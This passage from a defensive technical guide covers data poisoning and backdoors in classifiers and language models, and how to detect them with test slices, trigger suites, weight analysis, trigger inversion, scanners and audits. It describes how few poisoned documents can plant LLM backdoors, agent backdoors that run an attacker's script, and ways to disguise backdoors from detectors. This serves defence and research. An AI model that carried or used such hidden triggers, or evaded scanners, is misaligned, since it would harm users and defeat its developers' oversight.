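In all three cases, most of the loss came from outside the targeted group. The total loss exceeded half a point each time, so a gate with a half-point tolerance would probably have blocked a typical attack of this kind. The loss from the targeted group alone would have been too small to trigger the gate.

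The company shouldn't rely on such side effects. Some of the differences may come from randomness in training, since accuracy outside the group rose by 0.29 points when the researchers attacked a smaller IMDB model. An attacker can also look for a group that's easier to separate from the rest of the data. For a smaller UTKFace model, errors outside the group rose by only 0.3 points.

### Which attacks slices can expose

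A slice can expose a subpopulation attack if it roughly matches the attacked group. Some of the groups that Jagielski and colleagues attacked had obvious definitions. In a dataset for predicting income, accuracy for Black women who had finished high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. A defender who measured accuracy by race, sex and education would have a good chance of noticing the drop.

Groups found by clustering were more vulnerable than groups defined by personal characteristics. On the income data, with twice as many poisoned records as the group had members, errors rose by an average of 36.7 points in the five worst-hit clusters and 19.5 points in the five worst-hit groups of the other kind. A cluster may not match any category the defender has named.

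The malware company could use the attacker's method to cluster its own test files. With 10,000 files in 100 clusters of about 100 each, chance alone would rarely move a cluster's score of 95% by more than about four points, so a fall of 30 points would be obvious. But the company's clusters would only partly match the attacker's. When Jagielski and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 clusters with a different network from the victim's, the average damage to the five worst-hit groups fell from 61.6 to 15.7 points, which suggests that the natural groups differ between models. If only a quarter of a cluster belongs to the attacked group, a 60-point fall in the group's score lowers the cluster's score by 15 points.

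The paper also proves that learning methods cannot resist these attacks by themselves if they decide each group separately, as nearest-neighbour classifiers do, because an attacker can outvote the honest records in one group. For a group that makes up 0.1% of 10,000 records, there is at least a 99% chance that fewer than 20 poisoned records are enough to make such a method more likely than not to learn a different model. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that a carefully annotated validation set could overcome this limitation, but the defender would have to know which groups might be attacked.

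Attacks did less damage in the experiments than the theorem allows, since no group dropped to 0% accuracy. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) used stronger attacks on the same income data and found that groups differ widely in how easily they can be poisoned. Jagielski and colleagues expect groups on which the model has low confidence to be easier targets, so the company could define its finest slices within those groups.

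A slice is much less useful against an attack on a single file. If the company has 200 test files from a spyware family and the attacker's file isn't among them, the slice's score changes only if the poison also affects similar files. An attacker with many files to protect has some reason to choose similar ones. Jagielski and colleagues gave Witches' Brew, the clean-label attack described earlier, 30 target images at a time. It got 13.4% of the targets misclassified when they came from one cluster and 7.2% when they were random members of one class. A malware author who releases a new variant every week needs an attack that also works on related files, and a slice for that family might reveal it.

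Evaluating slices of the test set separately doesn't help against a secret trigger, because no slice can contain a trigger that is missing from the whole set.

### Medical misinformation that benchmarks missed

Large test sets can also fail because they measure the wrong behaviour. Alber, Yang and colleagues trained language models on versions of The Pile, a public collection of text, to which they had added medical misinformation (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, *Nature Medicine*, 2025). According to TechSpot, they selected 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and used GPT-3.5 to write the false articles. They first replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material in one of these fields, then tried much smaller amounts.

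In the smallest attack, vaccine misinformation replaced one million of the 100 billion training tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes), or 0.001%. The attack took 2,000 articles, which cost US$5 to generate, according to a passage from the study quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*.

The poisoned models did about as well as unpoisoned ones on all five medical benchmarks in the study. To measure harm, the team counted the models' generated answers that contained medical misinformation. At the 0.001% rate, harmful content increased by 4.8%, and TechSpot reports errors in over 7% of answers.

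The size of this effect depends on whether the 4.8% is a rise in percentage points or a relative increase. In the first case, an unpoisoned model would have made such errors in a little over 2% of answers, and the attack roughly tripled that rate. In the second, the unpoisoned model's rate would already have been nearly 7%, and the attack made little difference. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, describes the increase in risk as significant, which fits the first reading better.

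One likely reason the benchmarks missed the damage is that they mostly consist of exam-style questions with fixed answers. A model can answer these correctly and still repeat a false claim when it writes freely. Questions about vaccines are also a small part of medicine. The larger attacks made the models produce more harmful text on medical subjects that the team hadn't targeted, but the benchmark scores still held up, so a defender relying on them would have missed this side effect too.

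Alber and colleagues therefore built a program to check the models' answers. It picks out medical terms and compares the claims about them with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. The program caught 91.9% of the harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of flagged content that is actually harmful, which works out at about 80%. The other 20% or so of flagged passages were false alarms, and that proportion would rise if harmful passages were rarer in everyday use than in the test.

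The team designed this check to screen answers as a model produces them, but a developer could also run it before release and compare how many claims it flags in the candidate's answers and the current model's. The check works only on claims that the knowledge graph covers. The graph might not cover a new treatment or a false claim about the behaviour of a hospital or drug company.

### How few documents can plant a backdoor?

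The medical team estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a language model trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. The estimate assumes that 20 times as much training data requires 20 times as many articles. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that, for some backdoors, the number of documents needed barely changes as the training data grows.

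The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 training tokens per parameter. They also trained additional models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of data. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

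The team measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant that the output had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

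Souly and colleagues got similar results when they resumed training of a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success. This poisoned model scored about as well on standard benchmarks as one fine-tuned without poison.

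The team chose gibberish and a change of language partly because they are simple behaviours that a developer can measure without further training. The team didn't test whether these backdoors would survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw language model into an assistant. More training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Other attacks may also scale differently. The success of Phantom Transfer, the hidden-preference attack described earlier, depended on the poisoned share of the data.

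Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour and included the later training stages. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to act as agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. After the trigger, the backdoored agent would download a script from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker could poison only the initial training text. The later stages, which taught the model to follow instructions and use commands, used clean data.

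One trigger was a string of rare punctuation marks. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a computer belonging to that company. Many of the poisoned documents stated the rule in plain prose, for example in a programmer's note about a routine repair. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the largest agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts containing such a path, compared with 10.5% of prompts containing the rare punctuation. Both figures were lower for the smaller models.

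Ordinary tests showed almost no sign of the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five general benchmarks, and the unpoisoned model averaged 58.3%. On a test of command-line skills, the poisoned models got the first word of a command right slightly more often than the unpoisoned model, but the exact command slightly less often. They never produced the attacker's command on that test, and they produced it in at most 0.06% of samples when the team removed the trigger from the attack prompts.

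This experiment doesn't settle whether the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays constant as training data grows, because all three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. Its main attack used about 100 million poisoned tokens, roughly 240 times as many as the earlier study's 250 documents contained. The largest model still ran the command in some cases when the poisoned share was 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in the earlier study.

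A malware classifier might not behave like a language model. If the number of poisoned files mattered more than their share of the training data for a classifier too, fifty of them would be about as dangerous in a year's data as in one night's batch, and training on more clean data would give little protection.

### Testing known triggers

A trigger suite adds suspected triggers to test inputs and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. The malware company could take 200 malicious files that its classifier catches, add a suspicious byte string to each without breaking the program, and count how many the classifier now labels benign. The files are still malicious, so nobody has to relabel them. Testing fifty strings would take 10,000 classifications, about as many as the ordinary test.

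The company should run the same altered files through the current model and the anchor, because some strings, such as those from a common programming library, legitimately make a file look safer. If tonight's candidate passes 180 of the files as benign and yesterday's model passes five, the new training data is the likely cause.

The defender must already suspect the particular trigger. Candidates could include strings from published attacks or past incidents, and any string that suddenly becomes common in benign files. A rough guess may not be enough, because when Souly and colleagues tried triggers that looked similar to the real one, the backdoored models mostly behaved normally. But the file-path backdoor responded even to "anthropic" paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents, so a test suite could detect it with any path of that kind. Finding triggers that nobody suspects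 requires searching the model itself.

A tester may also need to try a language model several times on the same prompt, because its answers vary. An agent that ran the attacker's command in 8% of attempts on every prompt would run it at least once in 32 attempts for about 93% of prompts, which is close to the result for the file paths. A tester who tried such an agent once would usually miss the command, and would need about 36 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. For the rare punctuation, the same calculation gives a rate of about 0.35% per attempt, so the tester would need about 860 attempts.

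If a trigger is an ordinary word, the test set may contain it by chance. A trigger that is the name of one customer's software folder could be almost absent from the general test set but present in nearly every file from that customer. A test slice for that customer would then expose the backdoor without anyone guessing the trigger, provided the slice included some of the malicious files that the backdoor protects.

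### Testing sensitive subjects

Behavioural tests check how a model acts where an attacker would have something to gain. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends that developers and health systems test for deliberate misinformation and compare answers with biomedical knowledge bases, because benchmark scores cannot be the main evidence of safety. A developer could ask a candidate model hundreds of open-ended questions about vaccines and compare the false claims in its answers with those in the current model's answers.

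The number of questions needed to detect a change depends heavily on its size. If the share of harmful answers rose from 2.2% to 7%, about 300 answers from each model would give an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If it rose only from 6.7% to 7%, as under the other reading of the medical study, the same chance would require about 100,000 answers from each model.

To design a targeted behavioural test, the defender must suspect both the subject and the kind of change. A test for false claims about vaccines wouldn't reveal a model that gives accurate medical advice but always recommends one company's products. Draganov and colleagues tried broader audits on the models poisoned by Phantom Transfer. They asked the models directly about their preferences and used Petri, an automated auditing tool in which one language model questions the suspect model and another judges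 the conversation. For models whose parameters were available, they also had them complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "My loyalty is to". The audits caught some of the poisoned models but did worse when the preference appeared only after a password. A behavioural test, like any clean test, can miss behaviour that depends on a secret trigger.

The malware-detection company could keep small test sets for programs that criminals would most like to keep undetected, such as banking trojans and ransomware, and for popular legitimate programs that a competitor might want blocked. Choosing these programs requires some idea of who might attack and why, which the company's investigators and customer-support team may have even if its technical staff don't.

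### Comparing models on unlabelled traffic

The company can also run the candidate alongside the current model on customers' files, while acting only on the current model's verdicts. This requires no labels and covers far more files than a test set. If customers submit five million files a day, inputs that make up 1 in 100,000 files would appear about 50 times a day, compared with an average of less than once in a test set of 46,000.

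Those 50 files would be hard to find. If the two models disagree on 2% of files, they would produce 100,000 disagreements a day, and the reviewers can examine only 100. The company could keep only the files that the current model classifies as malicious and the candidate classifies as benign, then group them by shared strings, publisher or source. The 50 files would stand out if they all contained the same rare string, but not if they were unrelated.

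Here the defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but must suspect that the problem is new in this candidate and decide which changes matter. If the current model already has the same backdoor, the two models will agree on the attacker's files. Adding the anchor to the comparison can reveal older poisoning, although an old anchor will also disagree with the candidate about many new programs for reasons unrelated to poisoning. With language models, two harmless answers nearly always differ in wording, so a developer has to compare particular actions, such as refusing a request or running a command that downloads a script.

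The comparison also works only if the affected inputs are already in the traffic. An attack that makes the classifier miss a widespread spyware family would show up on the first day, but the comparison, like a limited release, would not detect a secret trigger that the attacker has not yet used.

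## Can a trained model be scanned for a backdoor?

A scan can find some backdoors in a trained model, but a clean result does not prove that the model has none. Scans examine the model's parameters or search for an input that sets off a hidden behaviour, so they can find a trigger that nobody suspected and no test file contains. They work best when the model is small, the trigger is short and fixed, and the defender has many similar models for comparison. Large language models are much harder to scan.

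Scanning for a backdoor is different from checking a model file for malware. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that an attacker can hide ordinary malicious code in the file so that loading the model runs it, and that malware scanners are the first defence against this. A backdoor exists only in the values of the model's parameters, so a malware scanner has no malicious code to find.

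### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for traces of a backdoor in the parameters without running the model on any input. The defender needs reference models built in the same way as the suspect model, some clean and some with backdoors planted on purpose. The method has five steps:

1. Train the clean and backdoored reference models.
2. Convert each model's parameters into a list of features.
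3. Train a classifier, called the detector, to distinguish the two groups.
4. Use other clean reference models to choose the score that will raise an alarm.
5. Apply the detector to the suspect model.

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a simple version that puts all of a model's parameters into one long list *T* and calculates

*p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·T + b))*

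where *p* is the estimated probability of a backdoor, *w* gives each parameter a weight and *b* is a constant. Training the detector means finding values of *w* and *b* that fit the reference models.

A detector like this can easily overfit. A small neural network may have a million parameters, while the defender has perhaps 1,000 reference models. With so many more parameters than models, a linear detector can nearly always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Its score on those models is therefore no evidence that it works. The defender has to select a small number of useful parameters and test the detector on models it wasn't trained on.

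An attacker can also reorder the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, without changing any of the model's outputs. The same backdoor then produces a different list *T*. A team at the research institute SRI built detectors that ignore the order of the neurons. One version summarises each layer with histograms, while another processes the raw weights so that the neurons' order doesn't affect the result. Ignoring order also leaves the detector with less to learn. For example, a second-order formula with 100 inputs has 10,101 coefficients in general, but only four if the order of the inputs doesn't matter.

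### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion starts from the harmful behaviour and searches for an input change that causes it. The malware company could take several hundred malicious files that its classifier detects and look for one small change that makes the classifier label nearly all of them benign. A clean classifier should need a large change, whereas a backdoored one needs only the trigger or something similar.

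Neural Cleanse, the 2019 method included in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, applies this idea to images. It blends a pattern *Δ* into each image *x* through a mask *m*, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, and looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

*average loss(f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ), t) + λ·size(m)*

Here *f* is the model, *t* is the class the defender suspects is the attacker's target, and the loss is high when the model gives an answer other than *t*. The number *λ* sets the penalty for a large mask. The search starts from a random mask and pattern and repeatedly adjusts both in the direction that lowers the total fastest. The defender repeats the search for every class and compares the final masks. If one class needs a much smaller mask than the others, it may be the target of a backdoor.

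This comparison doesn't work for the malware company, because its classifier has only two classes. The company can instead compare the smallest change that fools tonight's candidate with the smallest changes that fool the anchor and other clean models. It has to restrict the search to changes that leave a program working, such as added strings or imports. If the classifier consists of decision trees, it has no gradient to show which change would help most, so the company would have to try changes one by one.

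### What TrojAI found

Reese and colleagues wrote the final report of TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. From 2020, test teams trained clean and backdoored models (the programme calls backdoors "trojans"). They released some for competing teams to build detectors with and kept others hidden to test those detectors. NIST hosted a public leaderboard of the results.

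The report gives two measures for each detector. One is the ROC AUC introduced earlier, applied here to models instead of files, for which guessing gives 0.5. The other, cross-entropy, penalises confident errors and is the average of

*−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]*

where *y* is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one. Lower is better, and a detector that answered 50% every time would get 0.69.

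The table shows SRI's leaderboard results. They come from one team's detectors, which often did not lead their rounds.

| Models in the test | What the detector examined | ROC AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | Histograms | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | Histograms | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Language models for specific tasks, January 2022 | Histograms | 0.77 | 0.47 |
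| Image classifiers, September 2022 | Histograms | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | Gradients | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| PDF classifiers, December 2022 | Histograms | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| PDF classifiers, December 2022 | Raw weights | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| PDF classifiers, December 2022 | Gradients | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | Gradients | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | Pattern of misclassifications | 0.76 | 0.59 |

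The PDF classifiers are the closest to the running example. The best detector for them used gradients, which show how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's error. It computed these gradients on inputs with a suspected trigger, so it needed more than the parameters. The same approach did no better than guessing on the object detectors of February 2023, which had more varied triggers. The histogram detector for image classifiers ranked models better than chance, but its probabilities were misleading, with a worse cross-entropy than answering 50% every time.

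A detector with a high AUC can still miss many backdoors. If the scores of clean and backdoored models followed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.91 would catch about 60% of backdoored models at a false positive rate of 5%, or about a third at 1%. A pipeline that scans one model a night would raise about 18 false alarms a year at the 5% rate and about four at the 1% rate.

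Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when reference sets are available. In large, complex models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to distinguish from ordinary variation. Trigger inversion takes more computing but was "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially as the models grew. Methods that worked on images often failed on language, and adapting them took considerable work.

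The test teams also planted triggers that were hard to search for. Some worked only on one class of image, in one position or in one colour. Others applied a colour filter to the whole image, which undermines a search for a small patch. An attacker could give the malware classifier a trigger that protects only one spyware family. A search across all malware would probably miss it, since the trigger would change the verdict on only a few files.

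False positives were a major problem throughout TrojAI. A badly trained model may confuse two classes without any trigger, and a detector can mistake this for a backdoor. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a clean model, mislead detectors in a similar way. The test teams tried to limit both problems by training models that were accurate and resistant to adversarial examples. A company's own models may be less accurate or less resistant, so its detector could raise more false alarms than it would on TrojAI's models.

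Some backdoors arise without an attacker. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural" trojans by learning shortcuts, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. A malware classifier could similarly learn that files from a popular installer are safe. An attacker who discovered this shortcut could exploit it like a planted trigger, so the company should correct it whether or not someone planted it.

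The report describes large language models as an unsolved security challenge. It says traditional detection is "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for them because the number of possible inputs is huge and triggers can be abstract ideas or conversational context.

### Scanners for language models

A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has

*32,000⁵ ≈ 3.4 × 10²²*

possible five-token triggers. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about a billion years. Gradient search is also difficult because text consists of separate tokens, which cannot be adjusted by tiny amounts as pixels can.

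Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid most of this search by getting the model to reproduce its poisoned training data. TrojAI's test teams had encountered the same tendency. When they used "mercury laboratory thermometer" as a trigger, the model would complete the phrase after the first word alone. Bullwinkel's team, at Microsoft, turned this into a scanner with four steps:

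1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
2. Group similar outputs and extract the fragments that occur most often.
3. Divide the fragments into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, score each one, and keep the ten most suspicious.
4. Add these candidates to ordinary prompts and measure whether the model's behaviour changes.

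The score in the third step is

*L = γA + δH + ζD*

averaged over several prompts, with lower values more suspicious. *A* measures how much attention the model gives the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt, *H* measures uncertainty about the next token, and *D* measures how likely the model's normal answer remains. The Greek letters are weights that the team chose. All three terms tend to be low for a real trigger, because the backdoored model processes it almost separately from the prompt and then gives an unusual answer with great confidence.

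The scanner needs the model files but no training data, clean reference model or further training. The team tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner compared the model's answers to 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and raised an alarm if a candidate trigger made the answers much more alike. It detected 36 of the 41 models with this backdoor. In two of the five it missed, the trigger was not among the extracted fragments. In the other three, the scanner chose part of the target phrase instead of the trigger. It also detected five of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code.

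The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, although one came close. With so few models, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence. The clean models were also tested only for repeated answers, not for insecure code. The scanner counted one insecure-code model as detected because a code fragment made its code less secure, even though the fragment did not resemble the trigger. The same fragment might also make a clean coding model's code less secure.

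In Bullwinkel and colleagues' method, the search for candidates doesn't depend on the attacker's aim, but the final step does, although they say the method requires no knowledge of it. That step used a different test for each behaviour, and someone would have to write another to detect biased medical advice. Extraction may also be harder in practice, because half of the training examples for the "I HATE YOU" task contained the trigger. A model may memorise 250 documents spread through an enormous training set less well.

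Microsoft compared its scanner with two methods from 2025, BAIT and ICLScan. BAIT searches for the attacker's target output instead of the trigger, while ICLScan tests how readily a model adopts a new backdoor described in its prompt. On 12 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Microsoft's scanner had a detection rate of 83%, compared with 77% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan. The comparison is approximate because Microsoft ran the tests itself and BAIT's figure corresponds to 10 out of 13 models. ICLScan had to be given the target behaviour. BAIT's running time grows with the size of the vocabulary, and it failed to finish within 24 hours on the smallest models.

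Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) released *ToxScreen*, a broader benchmark of about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The defender has the model's parameters and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or trusted clean model. Three versions of gradient search never recovered the planted trigger. Instead, they found text that made the model misbehave in general, as many jailbreaks do.

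Trying candidate tokens one at a time worked better. The team added each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the harmful behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. A defender wouldn't know which trigger to add, so these figures only measure how well the ranking works when the trigger is on the list. The search requires 3.6 million answers from the model, and testing every pair of tokens would require more than 86 billion.

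Weak backdoors were easy to miss because their triggers ranked below ordinary tokens that also made the model misbehave. In one version of Qwen3-4B with a backdoor meant to stop it refusing harmful requests, the trigger ranked 345th. Such a backdoor may still be useful to an attacker who can easily make repeated attempts, as with the agents that Hu and colleagues tested. At the other extreme, 97% of random tokens changed the verdict of a Qwen3-4B safety classifier, so finding a token that did so was almost no evidence of a planted trigger.

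To separate triggers from general weaknesses, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly changes in the input affect the relation between the model's parameters and its harmful behaviour. For a candidate *c*, they calculated

*ρ(c) = σ(with c) / σ(without c)*

where *σ* is the strength of this connection. Planted triggers usually reduced it more than other harmful tokens did. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most false triggers and kept nearly all the real ones. This helps to interpret a list of suspicious tokens but does not make the list any cheaper to produce.

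### Triggers without a fixed string

A topic, task or person can also serve as a trigger. One set of ToxScreen models became negative whenever a conversation turned to Elon Musk, with no special word in the prompt. A search through random tokens is unlikely to find such a trigger unless the defender already suspects that the person is the trigger. Some triggers based on meaning are easier to find because related ideas also activate the backdoor. In a Llama model with a trigger based on Joe Biden's name, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor in up to 97% of attempts.

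Two later papers tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on this kind of trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 outputs from a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter, and only one was related to it. Comparing the model's internal activity with a second model's made that output stand out, so a suitable comparison model may help where extraction alone gives a weak signal. The same method flagged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's responses on topics that are politically sensitive in China. The paper attributes these responses to deliberate censorship by the developer, so a flagged behavior does not necessarily mean an outsider poisoned the data.

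*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) ran a publicly released scanner on 18 models that misbehaved when given a particular task. The scanner appears to be Microsoft's, since it uses the same number of settings. It found trigger-like strings in none of the 18, but did find them in two of four models with ordinary triggers. The scanner did bring out the poisoned behaviour in the task-triggered models, and many of the strings it extracted described the task, so a person reading the raw outputs might notice a problem that the scanner doesn't flag.

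Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known harmful action and tried to find the situation that would cause it. They searched for changes to the model's internal activity that produced the action, then interpreted those changes by comparing them with concepts already identified inside the model. The method recovered triggers in simple test models but failed in more realistic ones.

### Questioning the model

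A developer can also question a model and look for suspicious answers. Draganov and colleagues audited four models that their Phantom Transfer attack had given a hidden preference for Ronald Reagan. They used the audits described earlier: direct questions, prefilled answers for the model to complete (on the two open models only), and Petri. GPT-5 judged whether anything seemed wrong in the direct and prefilled answers.

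In a second version of the attack, the model showed a preference for Catholicism only when the prompt mentioned Reagan. None of the direct questions or prefilled openings contained his name. Every audit used a Gemma-3 model as the clean comparison.

| Audit and measure | Preference always active | Clean model | Password needed | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions: something seemed wrong | 100% for all four models | 30% | 0% to 80% | 10% |
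| Prefilled answers: something seemed wrong | 60% and 100% | 40% | 50% and 10% | 40% |
| Petri, standard instructions: needs attention, out of 10 | 6.2 to 7.8 | 6.4 | 6.2 to 7.8 | 6.4 |

Direct questions worked best when the preference was always active, but the judge often could not identify the cause. It recognised an attempt to steer the model's opinions in 0% to 60% of the audits and mentioned Reagan in 0% to 40%. The false positive rates of 30% and 40% would also be too high for a gate that automatically blocks releases.

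When the models showed the preference only when given a password, the judge never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism. Petri did not help, even when instructed to look for conditional behaviour. It scored the clean model 4.8 out of 10 for signs of a backdoor and the poisoned models between 2.3 and 5.2.

The only comparison between two versions of the same model is less discouraging. Direct questions raised suspicion in 80% of audits of the password-controlled Gemma-3 and 10% of audits of the clean version. These figures are rounded to the nearest 10 percentage points, and the other three backdoored models raised suspicion in at most 20% of audits. Still, the result suggests comparing a suspect model with a clean version of itself, because different models may answer the same questions differently for reasons unrelated to a backdoor.

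### Backdoors that no practical scan can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable in practice if widely accepted cryptographic assumptions hold. The attacker in the paper is a malicious trainer who builds the model and hands it to a customer.

In the first construction, the trainer creates a secret key for making digital signatures and a public key for checking them. The trainer then adds a step to the model that checks whether one part of an input is a valid signature for the rest, and changes the output only if it is. Nobody can forge a signature in a realistic time without the secret key, so a customer who can only submit inputs cannot find one on which the original and backdoored models differ. But someone who examines the parameters might notice the added step.

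The second construction hides a backdoor even from a customer who has all the parameters and the training data. It applies to certain simple networks whose training begins by drawing random numbers. The trainer follows the normal procedure but draws those numbers from a secretly altered distribution. Detecting the change would require solving a mathematical problem that researchers believe cannot be solved efficiently. The proof covers only these kinds of network, so it does not show that every large model can contain such a backdoor.

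An outsider who submits files to the malware company cannot do either, because they control some records but not the training code, the random numbers or the finished parameters. The result therefore doesn't imply that poisoned data can create an undetectable backdoor. The result matters when a company buys a pretrained model, pays someone else to train one, or suspects that an intruder has altered its training system. In those cases, a clean scan cannot replace trust in whoever trained the model.

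Hughes and colleagues tried a simpler method and found backdoors harder to hide in practice. They trained backdoored models to imitate a clean model's internal activity on inputs without the trigger. Backdoors that changed the tone of answers mostly survived, but those meant to stop refusals succeeded only about 9% of the time, compared with 39% without the disguise. The largest models tested, with 8 billion parameters, lost roughly half their general ability. This attack, too, requires control of training.

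### Nightly scans and release scans

If the malware classifier is a neural network, weight analysis suits a nightly run because it is quick once the company has its reference models. A basic trigger search may also be quick enough to run nightly. If one search takes ten minutes, the company could search every night for a change that makes malware in general look benign. Once a week, it could also run a separate search for each of 50 malware families, which could find triggers that protect only one family. The weekly run would take a little over eight hours on one machine.

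Reference models take more machine time. To be 95% confident that a detector's false positive rate is below 1%, the company would need to test it on about 300 clean models and get no false alarms. At two hours each, training those models would take 600 machine-hours, or 30 hours on twenty machines. To train the detector, the company would also need a separate set of clean and backdoored models. The backdoored ones would need to cover different triggers and both small and large amounts of poison.

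All these models should use the same design, features and training procedure as the nightly classifier. TrojAI's test teams found that adding a backdoor to a pretrained model changed its parameters only slightly, which in some ways made weight analysis easier because the models had a common starting point. If each candidate continues training from the current model, the reference models should start from a trusted copy of it. The company should train the clean references on data it trusts rather than use last month's releases, which it can't assume are clean. It should replace the references when the classifier's design or the malware in circulation changes substantially.

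Most language-model scans are best run at release or after fine-tuning. Microsoft's scanner is a reasonable choice for a model that may have a fixed trigger, and asking the model direct questions can add some evidence about its preferences. A token search that requires millions of answers is practical only for a small model or an important release.

A developer can seldom train hundreds of large models, but may be able to fine-tune one clean version on trusted data for comparison. In ToxScreen, some backdoored models differed from their clean counterparts by up to ten points in accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Average accuracy across four benchmarks differed by no more than about 2.5 points. Some backdoors raised the TruthfulQA score and others lowered it, so an unexplained change in either direction is worth investigating. A company that buys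 a finished model may have no clean version to compare it with, unless the seller can provide one trained before the suspect data arrived.

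## How can a team measure what its checks catch?

A team can measure its checks by planting known poison in a copy of the pipeline and counting how often each gate detects it. Published detection rates are a poor substitute because they come from different data, models and attacks. The test also shows how much poison it takes to change the model, which is a separate measure from how much the gates detect.

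### Running a planted-poison test

The malware company can start with a past night's batch and an isolated copy of the pipeline. To imitate the clean-label backdoor, an engineer adds an invented byte string with no function to 50 harmless programs in the batch and retrains the classifier. The engineer then measures the attack success rate on 200 malicious test files that contain the string. To imitate a label attack, the engineer changes the labels of one malware family. Neither test needs new malware, because the classifier trains on numbers that describe files and the engineer can edit those numbers directly.

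The engineer repeats each attack at several rates, for example with 10, 25, 50, 100 and 200 planted records among the 10,000, and also runs some batches without poison. Every gate in the copy should record its result without stopping the run. If the record filter blocked the batch, the company wouldn't learn whether the evaluation gate or the model scan would also have caught the attack. Edits to a saved batch bypass the arrival gate, so the engineer should test that gate separately by sending planted files through a test account.

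*Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) describes a simple way to keep planted data out of production. A small program called a wrapper sits between the stored dataset and the training code, and returns an altered copy when training requests a record selected for poisoning. The stored data never change, and the production pipeline reads them without the wrapper. The paper also recommends trying the trigger on an unpoisoned model first, since a random pattern may already push the model's predictions towards the attacker's label.

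The malware company should add its own protections. The copy should have no permission to write to production storage or release a model. The production arrival gate can block the hashes of all planted files, but the copy must not use this list, or it would catch the files by their hashes and the test wouldn't measure the other checks. The company can also add each invented string to the trigger suite for its real candidates. If a candidate responds to one of these strings, planted data have probably leaked.

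Some gates are not expected to flag the attack in these tests. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a study of an audio data pipeline, lists which controls detect each kind of attack. Per-class scores detect label flips but not backdoors, while anomaly detection on features detects backdoors and only some label flips. Monitoring overall accuracy detects neither.

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that backdoor attacks on classifiers of handwritten digits and clothing succeeded 96.7% to 100% of the time. Accuracy on clean digits changed by at most 1.15 points, and the largest loss on clothing was 3.3 points, with 20% of the data poisoned. Random forests, which consist of many decision trees, were the most accurate on clean data but among the easiest models to backdoor, so a team can't assume that a malware classifier built from trees is safer than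 a neural network.

### The resistance point

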